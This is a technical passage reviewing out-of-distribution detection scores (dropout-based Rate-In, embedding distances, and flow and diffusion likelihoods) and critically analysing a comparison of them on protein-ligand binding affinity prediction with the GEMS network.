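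The figures in brackets depend on the plain accuracy as well as on the uncertainty estimates. Discarding images at random leaves the average accuracy unchanged, so an uncertainty score is useful to the extent that it raises the bracketed figure above the plain accuracy. On TissueMNIST, at the 0.05 setting, that gain is 0.16 for Rate-In and 0.14 for a constant rate. On PathMNIST, the gains are 0.08 and 0.09 respectively. Most of Rate-In's lead at this setting therefore comes from more accurate predictions, and there is little sign that it ranks images better by uncertainty.

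The segmentation tests give better evidence for the uncertainty estimates. Rate-In had a calibration error of 0.0049 in the prostate's transitional zone, compared with 0.0107 for the constant rate, when the target loss and the constant rate were both 0.10. Its uncertainty was also more concentrated at the organ's edges, where mistakes are common. For the liver, the calibration errors were almost the same, at 0.0047 and 0.0049.

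*Rate-In* also tests shifted data, using images with artificial faults such as blur, altered contrast and air bubbles. On the corrupted TissueMNIST images, accuracy at the 0.10 setting was 0.59 with Rate-In and 0.30 with a constant rate, compared with 0.65 without dropout. These results show how well predictions on corrupted images withstand dropout, but not whether corrupted images get higher uncertainty than clean ones, which an OOD score requires.

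One result is discouraging for that purpose. Air bubbles in images of blood cells cut the accuracy from 0.97 to 0.18. Rate-In, with a target loss of 0.05, had an accuracy of 0.19 on these images. Discarding the most uncertain images gave an average accuracy of 0.17, slightly worse than discarding images at random.

### A score with three terms

Graber and colleagues assume that ID inputs tolerate high dropout rates and that OOD inputs are fragile. Their score is

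$$s(x) = \sigma^2_{\text{pred}} + 0.3\,\sigma^2_{\text{rate}} + 0.2\,\frac{\bar{n}}{20}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{pred}}$ is the variance of the predictions over the 30 final passes, $\sigma^2_{\text{rate}}$ is the variance of the chosen rates across layers, and $\bar{n}$ is the average number of iterations per layer. A search that uses all 20 iterations in every layer adds 0.2 to the score.

The table shows the score calculation for two inputs to a network with three dropout layers, using invented numbers. Input A is familiar and input B is unfamiliar. For simplicity, the prediction variance is $p/(1-p)$ times the prediction's sensitivity to dropout. Here $p$ is the average of the three dropout rates, and the sensitivity is 0.3 for A and 1.2 for B.

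| | Input A (familiar) | Input B (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen rates | 0.33, 0.36, 0.40 | 0.12, 0.10, 0.09 |
| Average iterations | 3 | 11 |
| Prediction variance | 0.172 | 0.141 |
| 0.3 × rate variance | 0.0004 | 0.00004 |
| 0.2 × share of iterations | 0.030 | 0.110 |
| **Score** | **0.202** | **0.251** |

At a fixed rate of 0.3, the prediction variances would be 0.13 for A and 0.51 for B, so ordinary MC dropout would rank the inputs correctly. Rate-In lowers B's rates because B is fragile, which removes the extra variance that should have flagged it. B still scores higher, but only because its search took longer.

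This argument is based on the design of the score, and Graber and colleagues did not test the three terms separately. The reversal would not happen if B's sensitivity were ten times A's instead of four times, because B would then keep the larger prediction variance at the same dropout rates.

The rate variance is unlikely to make up for a lost signal. Halving every rate divides their variance by four, so an input that is equally fragile in all layers gets a lower value. The variance rises only if some layers are much more fragile than others. It also adds little to the score, at most about 0.07 with rates between 0.04 and 0.9.

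The number of iterations doesn't clearly measure fragility either, because it depends on how far the final rate is above or below the starting value of 0.3. Reaching about 0.1 takes roughly ten reductions, and reaching about 0.8 takes roughly ten increases. A very fragile layer and a very robust one can therefore add the same amount to the score, even though they are opposites under the method's premise. Starting the search at 0.9 would remove this ambiguity, because a longer search would then always mean a lower rate.

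The fixed weights also make the ranking depend on the units of the target, because the prediction variance is in squared target units and the other two terms have no units. Suppose the table uses logarithmic affinity units and the user converts the predictions to binding energies in kilojoules per mole. One logarithmic unit is about 5.7 kilojoules per mole at room temperature, so every prediction variance grows by a factor of about 33. The scores become about 5.6 for A and 4.7 for B, so A, the familiar input, now looks less familiar than B, even though the network and inputs are the same. This too is a deduction from the formula, which Graber and colleagues applied to only one target.

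A user could remove the dependence on units by dividing each term by its standard deviation over held-out ID inputs. The user could also run the final passes at a fixed rate, to keep the prediction variance from shrinking, and use low Rate-In rates as a separate sign of fragility. Graber and colleagues tested neither change.

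## Embedding-based and likelihood-based scores

Embedding-based and likelihood-based scores compare an input directly with the training data, whereas a dropout score measures how stable the prediction is. An embedding-based score measures how far the input's embedding in the trained regression model lies from the training embeddings. A likelihood-based score flags inputs that have low probability density under a separate generative model, trained on the training inputs alone. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses much the same division and puts MC dropout in a third group, the scores computed from a model's outputs.

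### Distances between embeddings

Let $e(x)$ be the embedding of an input, a vector with $d$ coordinates. The Mahalanobis distance is

$$D(x) = \sqrt{(e(x)-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e(x)-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the training embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. The inverse covariance measures each direction in units of its own spread. If one coordinate has a standard deviation of 2 and another of 0.5, and they are uncorrelated, a shift of 2 gives a distance of 1 along the first and 4 along the second. The inverse does not exist if some coordinates are constant or there are fewer examples than coordinates, so Graber and colleagues add a small constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$.

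The $k$-nearest-neighbour distance is the average distance to the $k$ closest training embeddings, $e(x^{(1)}), \ldots, e(x^{(k)})$:

$$S_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big\|e(x)-e(x^{(i)})\big\|.$$

The nearest-neighbour distance makes no assumption about the shape of the training data, which matters when the data form clusters. Suppose the embeddings have one coordinate and form tight clusters at −1 and 1. Their mean is 0, so the Mahalanobis distance is lowest in the middle of the gap. The dropout variance of the network that predicts $|x|$ fails in the same way. The nearest-neighbour distance is about 1 in the middle and close to 0 in the clusters. For classifiers, the Mahalanobis distance can avoid the problem by using a separate mean for each class, but a regression dataset has no classes.

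Graber and colleagues also apply three older anomaly detectors to the GEMS embeddings:

- Local outlier factor compares the density of training points around an input with the density around its neighbours.
- Isolation forest splits the data at random and gives a high score to inputs that end up alone after few splits.
- A one-class SVM (support vector machine) draws a boundary around most of the training data and scores an input by its position relative to that boundary.

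All of these scores are estimated from a finite set of training embeddings. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, show that the distance to a class mean has a sampling error of roughly $\sigma_u/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma_u$ is the spread of the $n$ reference points in the direction of the input. For a single mean over the 10,510 training complexes of GEMS, the error would be a negligible 1% or so of the spread, but with 25 reference points it would be 20%. In their tests on image classifiers, the inputs with the largest distances tended to have the most reproducible scores, so a large distance doesn't imply an unstable score.

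Coordinates unaffected by a shift can make it harder to detect with the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the training embeddings have independent coordinates with unit variance, and OOD embeddings differ only by a shift of 5 in one of them. With two coordinates, an OOD input has a larger Mahalanobis distance than an ID input about 99.9% of the time. This falls to about 91% with 64 coordinates and about 77% with 256, because random variation in the other coordinates adds up.

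Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect on image classifiers in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Keeping only the directions that best separated ID from OOD embeddings raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions requires OOD examples, and in their tests the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

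### What a regression encoder discards

The encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into an embedding. Training pushes it to keep information that helps predict the target, but not to keep anything else. Suppose the target is exactly $3x_1$ and the inputs have a hundred other features. An encoder that outputs only $x_1$ fits the data perfectly. Two inputs with the same $x_1$ then get the same embedding, however much they differ otherwise, so distances between embeddings can't distinguish them. Dropout applied after the embedding can't either, because the variance it produces depends only on the embedding.

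van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, call this feature collapse. Li and colleagues give an example from classification. They trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. None of its classes required features that separate dogs from cats, and the embeddings of the two overlapped heavily. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537.

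How much information an encoder discards depends on the property it is trained to predict. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) compares networks that predict different properties of crystalline materials. The refractive index depends strongly on which elements a material contains, so training a network to predict it favors keeping that information. The bulk modulus, a material's resistance to compression, may be predictable from coarser quantities such as density and average bond stiffness. A material from a chemical family missing from the training data can then look ordinary in the embedding despite its new composition.

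They train a small classifier, called a probe, on embeddings labelled ID or OOD to find out which case applies. If the probe separates the two groups and the Mahalanobis distance does not, the information is in the embedding and a better detector might use it. If the probe also fails, they call this an "encoder bottleneck", and a better score on the same embeddings is unlikely to help. A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is gone, since another kind of classifier might still detect it.

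Van Amersfoort and colleagues prevent collapse with a training penalty that keeps the output sensitive enough to changes in the input. They call their explanation of why the penalty works speculative, and applying it to a pretrained model requires retraining. A user can instead take embeddings from an earlier layer. These have passed through fewer steps that could discard information, but they probably also contain more variation that is irrelevant to the shift. GEMS may retain more information than most affinity models because its inputs include embeddings from protein and chemical language models trained for other purposes.

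### Densities from flows and diffusion models

To compute a likelihood-based score, the user trains a generative model on the training inputs, without their targets, and scores a new input $x$ by $-\log p(x)$, where $p$ is the generative model's probability density. This score does not use the regression encoder.

A normalising flow is a network that turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = f(x)$ of the same size and can be run backwards without loss. Training makes the $z$ vectors follow a simple distribution, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the input:

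$$\log p(x) = \log p_z\big(f(x)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|.$$

The determinant corrects for stretching and squeezing. In one dimension, if $f(x) = x/2$, the input 2 becomes $z = 1$, where the standard normal density is 0.242. The flow squeezes every interval to half its length, so the density of the input is half as large, 0.121. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) explains how the layers of a flow make the determinant quick to compute. A typical layer leaves half the vector unchanged and uses it to compute the scales and shifts for the other half, so the log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the scales.

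A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training it receives inputs with Gaussian noise added, at levels from almost none to so much that the original is unrecognisable, and it estimates the clean input. Write $\hat{x}_0(x, t)$ for its estimate at noise level $t$, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1. These estimates define a deterministic path from any clean input to noise, the probability-flow ordinary differential equation (ODE):

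$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v(x,t) = \alpha(t)\big(x-\hat{x}_0(x,t)\big).$$

The positive factor $\alpha(t)$ depends only on how fast the noise increases. At each moment, the point moves directly away from the model's estimate of the clean input. The density follows from where the path ends and how much the flow stretches space along the way:

$$\log p(x_0) = \log p_1(x_1) + \int_0^1 \mathrm{tr}\left(\frac{\partial v}{\partial x}\right)dt.$$

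For example, suppose the data are standard normal in one dimension and the added noise reaches a variance of 99, so the final total variance is 100. The path that starts at 1 ends at 10. The final density there is 0.0242, and the flow has stretched space by a factor of 10, so the computed density at the start is 0.242, which matches the standard normal density at 1.

For a real model, the user has to follow the path in small steps. Graber and colleagues use a solver that needs two network evaluations per step, and they estimate the trace with random vectors. Their diffusion model covers the positions and types of the ligand's atoms, plus one carbon atom for each nearby amino acid of the protein. The model contains no information about binding affinity.

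### Complexity bias

Generative models often give OOD inputs a high density when they should give them a low one. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They report likelihoods in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

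| Training data | ID test images | OOD test images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the house numbers' advantage of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same effect, and stopping training early did not prevent it. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood than house numbers.

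Simple inputs tend to get high densities even from a perfect model. If ID inputs have distribution $P$ and OOD inputs $Q$, the average log-density of ID inputs minus that of OOD inputs is

$$H(Q) - H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, which is lower for less varied inputs. A perfect model has $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,p) = 0$. The difference is still negative if $Q$ has so much less entropy than $P$ that its divergence from the model doesn't make up for it. Suppose every one of 3,072 coordinates is standard normal in the training data and has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the OOD data. The entropy terms contribute −0.693 per coordinate and the divergence +0.318, so the OOD inputs have a log-density about 1,152 higher on average. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) starts from a decomposition of this kind and proposes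 to raise the entropy of OOD inputs after training, guided by a measure of similarity. It reports a better ordering on ten pairs of image datasets.

According to *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026), Serrà and colleagues identified input complexity, measured by compressed size, as the main cause of the misleading likelihoods. The same paper found the bias in rectified flows, which also compute likelihoods by following an ODE. The bias extends beyond images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026), the recordings of brain activity with the highest likelihoods were completely flat.

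Graber and colleagues attribute the high likelihoods of the carbonic anhydrases, whose ligands have fewer atoms than those in the training data, to complexity bias. The choice of units can also affect how the likelihoods of complexes of different sizes compare. Suppose complexes with 30 and 60 atoms have log-densities of −100 and −80 when distances are in ångströms. In picometres every coordinate is 100 times larger, and the log-density falls by $3(n-1)\ln 100$ for $n$ atoms (Graber and colleagues fix the centre of mass, which removes three coordinates). The log-densities become about −501 and −895, so the smaller complex now looks more typical. Li and colleagues make the general point that a density, unlike a probability, depends on the coordinates. Graber and colleagues' algorithm returns the total log-density without dividing by the number of atoms, so the choice of units may contribute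 to the result for the carbonic anhydrases.

### Typicality tests

One response to complexity bias is to treat unusually high densities as suspicious, as well as unusually low ones. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 coordinates, the density is highest at the zero vector, but practically no samples fall near it. Nearly all of them lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$, in a region called the typical set, because there is far more volume at that distance than near zero.

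Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turn this into a test. For a single input, the score is

$$\left|-\log p(x) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(-\log p(x_n)\big)\right|,$$

the gap between its negative log-density and the average over the training data. The threshold comes from held-out ID data. In the normal example, the average is about 4,359 and ID inputs vary around it with a standard deviation of about 39. OOD inputs with half the usual spread have an average of about 3,207, which is 29 standard deviations too low, so the test catches them easily.

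Real ID data can be much less concentrated. Graber and colleagues found a wide range of log-likelihoods in every dataset, and the range was wider where the ligands were more diverse (correlation 0.832). If the normal range is wide, a complex that is unusually simple can fall inside it. The test also works better on batches, where random variation averages out, than on the single inputs that regression users usually want to check.

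An OOD input can also have an average density. If half the coordinates have a variance of 0.25 and the other half 1.75, the average log-density is the same as for ID inputs. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) addresses cases like this by using a flow to turn the input into noise and testing whether the result looks Gaussian. An input with two variances would fail such a test despite its average density. Li and colleagues object that typicality has several definitions, which can give very different results, and that the choice among them can be arbitrary.

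### Likelihood ratios

Li and colleagues argue that $p(x)$ is the wrong quantity for detecting OOD inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is OOD rises with the ratio $p(x \mid \text{OOD})/p(x)$, which $p(x)$ alone does not determine. In their example, ID and OOD data come from normal distributions with means 0 and 2, respectively, and variance 1. The ratio is $e^{2x-2}$, which increases with $x$, so ranking inputs by $x$ is optimal and gives an AUROC of about 0.921. Ranking them by the true ID density gives about 0.855, so even in one dimension a perfect model of the training data is not the best detector.

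The ratio also doesn't depend on units, since a change of coordinates affects both densities equally. But computing it requires a model of the OOD inputs, which the user normally doesn't have. Nalisnick and colleagues (2019) describe a substitute by Ren and colleagues, a "background" model of perturbed versions of the original data. Properties that survive the perturbation, such as large areas of uniform colour, raise both densities, so their effects cancel in the ratio.

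Serrà and colleagues use a compression program as the background model and subtract the input's compressed length from its negative log-likelihood in bits. From the figures above, an average CIFAR-10 test image has a negative log-likelihood of about 10,640 bits and an average house number about 7,340. If the program compresses them to 12,000 and 8,000 bits, the corrected scores are −1,360 and −660, so the house number now has the higher score, as it should. Image compression is well developed, but protein-ligand complexes have no equally obvious compressor, and *The Signal in the Noise* notes that a good background model isn't always easy to construct.

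Every background model relies on an assumption about what OOD inputs will look like. Some such assumption seems unavoidable. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports recent theoretical results showing that no method can learn to detect OOD inputs in general without assumptions about how those inputs relate to ID data or about the class of possible detectors.

### Features of the diffusion trajectory

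Graber and colleagues keep the likelihood but add 18 measurements of the path that an input takes from data to noise. They expect ID inputs to follow short, smooth paths, because the diffusion model is well trained in regions with many training examples, and OOD inputs to follow longer, more irregular ones. One of the measurements is tortuosity, the length of the path divided by the straight-line distance between its ends. A path that goes 3 units in one direction and then 4 at a right angle has a length of 7 and ends 5 units from its start, so its tortuosity is 1.4. Other measurements include how abruptly the path changes direction and how strongly nearby points are pushed apart.

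Graber and colleagues put the 19 numbers on a common scale and reduce them to 15 combinations. They then fit one density to the ID examples and another to OOD examples, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio of the OOD density to the ID density. This is a likelihood ratio computed on features of the path instead of the input itself.

They describe the method as unsupervised, and it needs no affinity labels, but fitting the second density requires known OOD examples. For each held-out protein family, they fit it to some of that family's complexes and test the detector on others. A user who doesn't know which new protein family will appear can't do this. Fitting only the ID density would remove the requirement but lose the information the OOD examples provide.

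### When the scores disagree

Suppose a network's training embeddings are normally distributed with mean $(2, 0)$ and unit covariance, the output weights are $(1, 0)$ with no constant, and the user applies dropout to the embedding at a rate of 0.5. By the closed form, the dropout variance is the square of the embedding's first coordinate. The thresholds that 5% of ID inputs exceed are about 13.3 for the dropout variance and 2.45 for the Mahalanobis distance.

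| Embedding | Prediction | Dropout variance | Mahalanobis distance | Flagged by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 0)$, the training mean | 2 | 4 | 0 | neither |
| $(2, 5)$ | 2 | 4 | 5 | Mahalanobis |
| $(4, 0)$ | 4 | 16 | 2 | dropout |
| $(-2, 0)$ | −2 | 4 | 4 | Mahalanobis |

The input at $(2, 5)$ is clearly OOD, since only about four in a million training embeddings would be that far from the mean. Its dropout variance is the same as at the mean, so the dropout score doesn't detect the shift. But the output layer doesn't use the second coordinate, so the shift doesn't change the prediction. The Mahalanobis distance correctly detects the shift, but which score better predicts error depends on whether the second coordinate is irrelevant to the target.

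Van Amersfoort and colleagues discuss a similar example, in which a classifier needs only the first of two features and receives the input $(1, 1000)$. The classifier is right to ignore the second feature if it is the temperature on a distant planet, but if it is a medical measurement, an extreme value probably deserves attention. The training data contain no such values, so they can't show which case applies. For example, if age makes no difference to the right drug dose between 30 and 60, a model trained on adults in that range may ignore age and recommend an adult dose for a five-year-old.

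Lu and Ishwaran's detector, like the output layer, ignores differences that don't matter to the fitted model. It identifies the variables that do matter and compares a new input with training examples on those variables only. In the example, it would ignore the second coordinate and accept $(2, 5)$. This avoids false alarms about irrelevant changes, but the detector would also accept the child, because it relies on the fitted model to determine which variables matter.

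The dropout score is harder to defend in the other two rows, because the variance under dropout grows with the size of an activation and does not depend on its sign. The score misses $(-2, 0)$, where the prediction is four standard deviations below its usual value, and flags $(4, 0)$, even though about one in seven training embeddings are farther from the mean.

The score that detects shifts best may not be the best at predicting errors. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature-based methods were better than confidence-based ones at recognising OOD medical images but worse at identifying the images the classifier got wrong. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that generative models can't be used to assess whether a regression model or classifier is reliable on an ordinary ID input, because they have no access to the model being assessed.

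Li and colleagues go further and call using a supervised model's uncertainty for OOD detection "fundamentally misspecified". They argue that with unlimited ID data, exact epistemic uncertainty would vanish, yet OOD inputs would still exist. The argument is convincing for shift detection. It is a weaker objection when a user wants to know which predictions to discard. But that user needs an uncertainty estimate that increases with the error, and the example shows that dropout variance may not.

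### What each score requires

The table compares what a user needs to compute each score for a pretrained regression model. Every score requires held-out ID inputs to set a threshold. None requires the true targets, but the trajectory score requires examples labelled ID or OOD.

| Score | Training data | Access to activations | Second model | Labels | Passes per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dropout** | No | Yes, to drop units | No | No | Often 30 to 100, or 1 with the closed form |
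| **Mahalanobis** | Inputs, once | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| **Nearest neighbours** | Inputs, stored as embeddings | Yes | No | No | 1, plus a search |
| **Flow likelihood** | Inputs, for training | No | Yes | No | 1 through the flow |
| **Diffusion likelihood** | Inputs, for training | No | Yes | No | Many, 2 per step with Graber and colleagues' solver |
| **Trajectory features** | Inputs, for training | No | Yes | ID or OOD | As for diffusion likelihood |

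The embedding-based scores can use more passes than the table shows. Graber and colleagues average each GEMS embedding over several stochastic passes.

The scores also differ in how much storage they need. For embeddings with 256 coordinates, the Mahalanobis distance requires a mean and a covariance matrix, which take about 33,000 numbers regardless of the size of the training set. Nearest neighbours would require about 2.7 million numbers for 10,510 training complexes. A generative model needs the most computation at the start because it has to be trained. Graber and colleagues' diffusion model has about 6.4 million parameters and went through the training data 1,400 times. Its training needs no affinity measurements, though, so it could also learn from the many protein structures that lack them.

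If a model is released without its training data, the dropout score is the only one in the table that a user can compute as defined. The others would require a substitute set of inputs, and would then measure distance from that set instead of from the training data.

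## A direct comparison on protein-ligand binding

Graber and colleagues compared three kinds of score on the same protein-ligand complexes: Rate-In, which uses dropout; anomaly detectors on the embeddings; and a diffusion model's likelihood combined with 18 features of its trajectories. On average, the diffusion-based score separated unfamiliar complexes from familiar ones best, and the dropout score did worst. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the scores themselves, because the diffusion-based score had an advantage that the dropout score lacked.

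### The affinity model

All the dropout and embedding scores come from GEMS, a small network with about a million adjustable weights that Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*. GEMS represents a complex as a graph whose nodes are the ligand's atoms and the protein's amino acids within 5 ångströms of the ligand. Connections between nodes mark chemical bonds inside the ligand and closeness between ligand and protein.

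GEMS updates each node's features in two rounds, using the features of its neighbours. After each round, it pools all the nodes' features and uses the result to update a single vector describing the whole complex. The last dropout layer acts on this vector. Two fully connected layers with a ReLU between them then produce the prediction, so the closed form for dropout before a linear output is only a rough guide.

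The prediction is a binding affinity on a logarithmic scale, where a ligand that binds at one micromole per litre has a value of 6 and one that binds at one nanomole per litre has a value of 9. Graber and colleagues trained five GEMS networks on different parts of the 10,510 training complexes and averaged their predictions.

### The test sets

The seven protein families held out of PDBbind contain 5,454 complexes, about half of them involving kinases. The eighth test set is CASF2016, a standard benchmark with five complexes for each of 57 proteins.

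CASF2016 is a less clear case of distribution shift. Graber, Stockinger and colleagues found that 49% of the complexes in the CASF benchmarks had a close counterpart in PDBbind. Averaging the affinities of the five most similar training complexes predicted the CASF2016 affinities with a correlation of 0.716. They therefore removed training complexes that resembled a benchmark complex in protein, ligand and binding position, along with many near-duplicates within the training data. The same averaging then gave a correlation of 0.653.

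However, the filter keeps a similar training complex if its affinity differs from the benchmark complex's by more than one logarithmic unit. This makes sense for testing predictions, because a model that copied the training complex's affinity would be wrong. But it means that some CASF2016 complexes may still closely resemble training complexes, and a good shift detector should not flag those CASF2016 complexes.

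Graber and colleagues measured the remaining similarity between two complexes as the sum of ligand similarity (0 to 1), protein similarity (0 to 1), and 1 minus the distance in ångströms between the ligands' positions once the proteins are aligned. They set negative totals to zero. For example, a ligand similarity of 0.6, a protein similarity of 0.9 and a distance of 1.2 give a total of 1.3 out of a possible 3. By this measure, CASF2016 and the transporter proteins remained moderately similar to the training data, so both should be harder to detect than the other sets.

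### Results

The table shows each score's AUROC, with the standard deviation over repeated random samples. The embedding column gives the best of five detectors for each test set. The means in the last row weight all test sets equally.

| Test set | Complexes | Diffusion | Embedding | Rate-In |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CASF2016** | 285 | 0.708 ± 0.042 | 0.554 ± 0.019 | 0.444 ± 0.041 |
| **Kinases** (1nvq) | 2,714 | 0.842 ± 0.013 | 0.804 ± 0.007 | 0.581 ± 0.013 |
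| **Urokinase-type plasminogen activators** (1sqa) | 736 | 0.888 ± 0.013 | 0.928 ± 0.008 | 0.664 ± 0.024 |
| **Oestrogen receptors** (2p15) | 462 | 0.754 ± 0.034 | 0.721 ± 0.017 | 0.541 ± 0.039 |
| **HSP82 chaperones** (2vw5) | 207 | 0.939 ± 0.033 | 0.659 ± 0.033 | 0.439 ± 0.047 |
| **Carbonic anhydrases** (3dd0) | 475 | 0.951 ± 0.009 | 0.728 ± 0.019 | 0.337 ± 0.029 |
| **Transporter proteins** (3f3e) | 391 | 0.639 ± 0.061 | 0.919 ± 0.009 | 0.741 ± 0.032 |
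| **HIV-1 proteases** (3o9i) | 469 | 0.963 ± 0.006 | 0.922 ± 0.010 | 0.859 ± 0.024 |
| **Mean** | | **0.84** | **0.78** | **0.58** |

Rate-In has a lower AUROC than the embedding detectors on all eight sets. It beats the diffusion-based score only on the transporters. Leaving out CASF2016 as a doubtful case hardly changes the comparison, and the means become 0.85, 0.81 and 0.59.

Rate-In's AUROC is below 0.5 on three sets, but only the carbonic anhydrases show a clear reversal. The values for CASF2016 and the chaperones are within about one and a half standard deviations of chance, as is the value for the oestrogen receptors, which is above 0.5. So on half of the sets, Rate-In either gave little information about the shift or tended to rank in-distribution data as further out of distribution than the shifted data. Its AUROC exceeds 0.75 only on the HIV proteases.

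The diffusion-based score had a low AUROC on the transporters, which Graber and colleagues attribute to the transporters' remaining similarity to the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the best embedding detector separated the same complexes with an AUROC of 0.919. GEMS's embeddings contained information that distinguishes these complexes, and the diffusion-based score missed much of it.

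Even on the HIV proteases, where all three scores do well, they differ a great deal in the number of false alarms. Graber and colleagues chose a threshold for each score using labelled ID and OOD examples. At those thresholds, the scores would give the following results for 1,000 complexes of which 10 are HIV proteases:

| Score | HIV proteases flagged | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
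|---|---|---|---|
| **Diffusion** | 9.1 | 14 | 40% |
| **Embedding** | 8.4 | 104 | 7% |
| **Rate-In** | 8.9 | 234 | 4% |

Rate-In flags slightly more of the proteases than the embedding detector, but it also flags almost a quarter of the familiar complexes.

On the carbonic anhydrases, the Rate-In score could not be made useful at any threshold. The average share of OOD complexes flagged was 0.354, with a standard deviation of 0.472 over 100 repetitions. The standard deviation would be almost the same, 0.478, if every OOD complex were flagged in 35.4% of repetitions and none in the rest. The share of ID complexes not flagged varied just as much, so the threshold seems to have flagged nearly every complex in about a third of the repetitions and nearly none in the others.

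### Small ligands as a possible cause

The carbonic anhydrase set has smaller ligands than any other set. Graber and colleagues use this to explain why the plain likelihood fails on it, but they do not explain why Rate-In also fails there.

Small activations could be the cause, since they give a low dropout variance however unfamiliar the input is. The supplement to *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* gives a reason to suspect this. GEMS pools node features by summing them, which its designers chose after also trying averages and maxima. If each node adds 0.1 to one unit, the unit receives 2 from a complex with 20 nodes and 8 from one with 80. If that unit fed directly into a linear output, the larger complex would have 16 times the dropout variance. Averaging would remove this difference.

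The other results fit the same pattern. Rate-In's two highest AUROCs are on the HIV proteases, whose inhibitors are typically large, and on the transporters, which have by far the largest ligands. If ligand size explains the reversal on the carbonic anhydrases, it probably also explains part of the high AUROC on the HIV proteases, and Rate-In would then be detecting large ligands more than unfamiliar proteins.

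Nobody has tested this explanation. GEMS could have learned weights that compensate for size, and layers after the pooling may change the relation between size and variance. Rate-In also varies the dropout rates between inputs and adds two other terms to the variance. One test would be to compare each held-out complex only with training complexes that have about the same number of atoms. If AUROC then rose to 0.5 or above on the carbonic anhydrases and fell on the HIV proteases, size would be the likely cause.

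Averaging the dropout score with the plain likelihood would not have corrected it on the carbonic anhydrases, because both scores rank these proteins as more familiar than they are. The best embedding detector did not have this problem, though its AUROC was a modest 0.728.

### How fair the comparison is

The diffusion-based score had the largest advantage because Graber and colleagues fitted its detector to known examples of each family it then had to detect. Rate-In and the embedding detectors use OOD labels only to set a threshold, and the threshold does not affect the AUROC.

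Fitting to known OOD examples can turn a failing score into a good one. Suppose the log-likelihoods of ID complexes follow a standard normal distribution and those of the OOD carbonic anhydrases are one unit higher on average, with the same spread. A score that flags low likelihoods has an AUROC of 0.24. A density ratio fitted to both groups flags high likelihoods instead, which raises the AUROC to 0.76 without additional features.

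Graber and colleagues credit the trajectory features with correcting the likelihood's error on the carbonic anhydrases. The features may well help, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of fitting the OOD density to carbonic anhydrases. A better test would fit the density to six of the families and apply the detector to the seventh, which is closer to using it on a new kind of protein.

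The embedding detectors had a smaller advantage. For each test set, Graber and colleagues report the highest AUROC among the five, which they describe as a generous reference. The mean of 0.78 is therefore an upper limit on any single detector's mean. A user has to choose one detector in advance, and that detector might not beat Rate-In on every set.

Choosing with hindsight whether high or low scores count as suspicious on each set gives Rate-In similar help and raises its mean AUROC from 0.58 to 0.65. That is still well below the embedding detectors, and Rate-In scores higher only on CASF2016, by 0.002. The choice of detector could therefore explain some of the gap, but the dropout score looks weak even with this help.

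The choice of ID examples may also have favoured the other two scores. In the test of the diffusion-based score, the ID complexes come from the training data, and the diffusion model gave those slightly higher likelihoods than it gave the validation complexes. Some of the measured separation may therefore come from the fact that the model was trained on the ID complexes. Embedding detectors can have the same problem, because an ID test complex that is also among the reference embeddings is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero.

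Rate-In apparently doesn't benefit from this, because it hardly distinguishes validation complexes from the ones GEMS trained on (AUROC 0.503). Graber and colleagues don't report this check for the other scores. They could have avoided the question by using the 1,167 validation complexes as the ID examples throughout.

They think the comparison puts the diffusion model at a disadvantage, because GEMS learned from measured affinities and language-model features while the diffusion model had only the structures. This disadvantage is real and makes the diffusion model's likelihoods more impressive. But it concerns how the models learned about familiar complexes, and it does not offset the detector's access to examples from the unfamiliar family.

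The standard deviations in the table also leave out the uncertainty from variation between training runs, because no repetition retrains GEMS or the diffusion model. For the diffusion and embedding scores, each repetition keeps the same OOD test complexes and draws a new set of ID complexes, while each repetition for Rate-In uses a new 70/30 split of the data.

### Scores missing from the comparison

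Graber and colleagues did not test ordinary MC dropout, although GEMS was well suited to it because it was trained with dropout. The low AUROCs in the table are therefore evidence against Rate-In specifically. Ordinary MC dropout also depends on activations, so it could fail in the same cases, but it could also do better, because Rate-In lowers the dropout rates for the inputs that dropout disturbs most.

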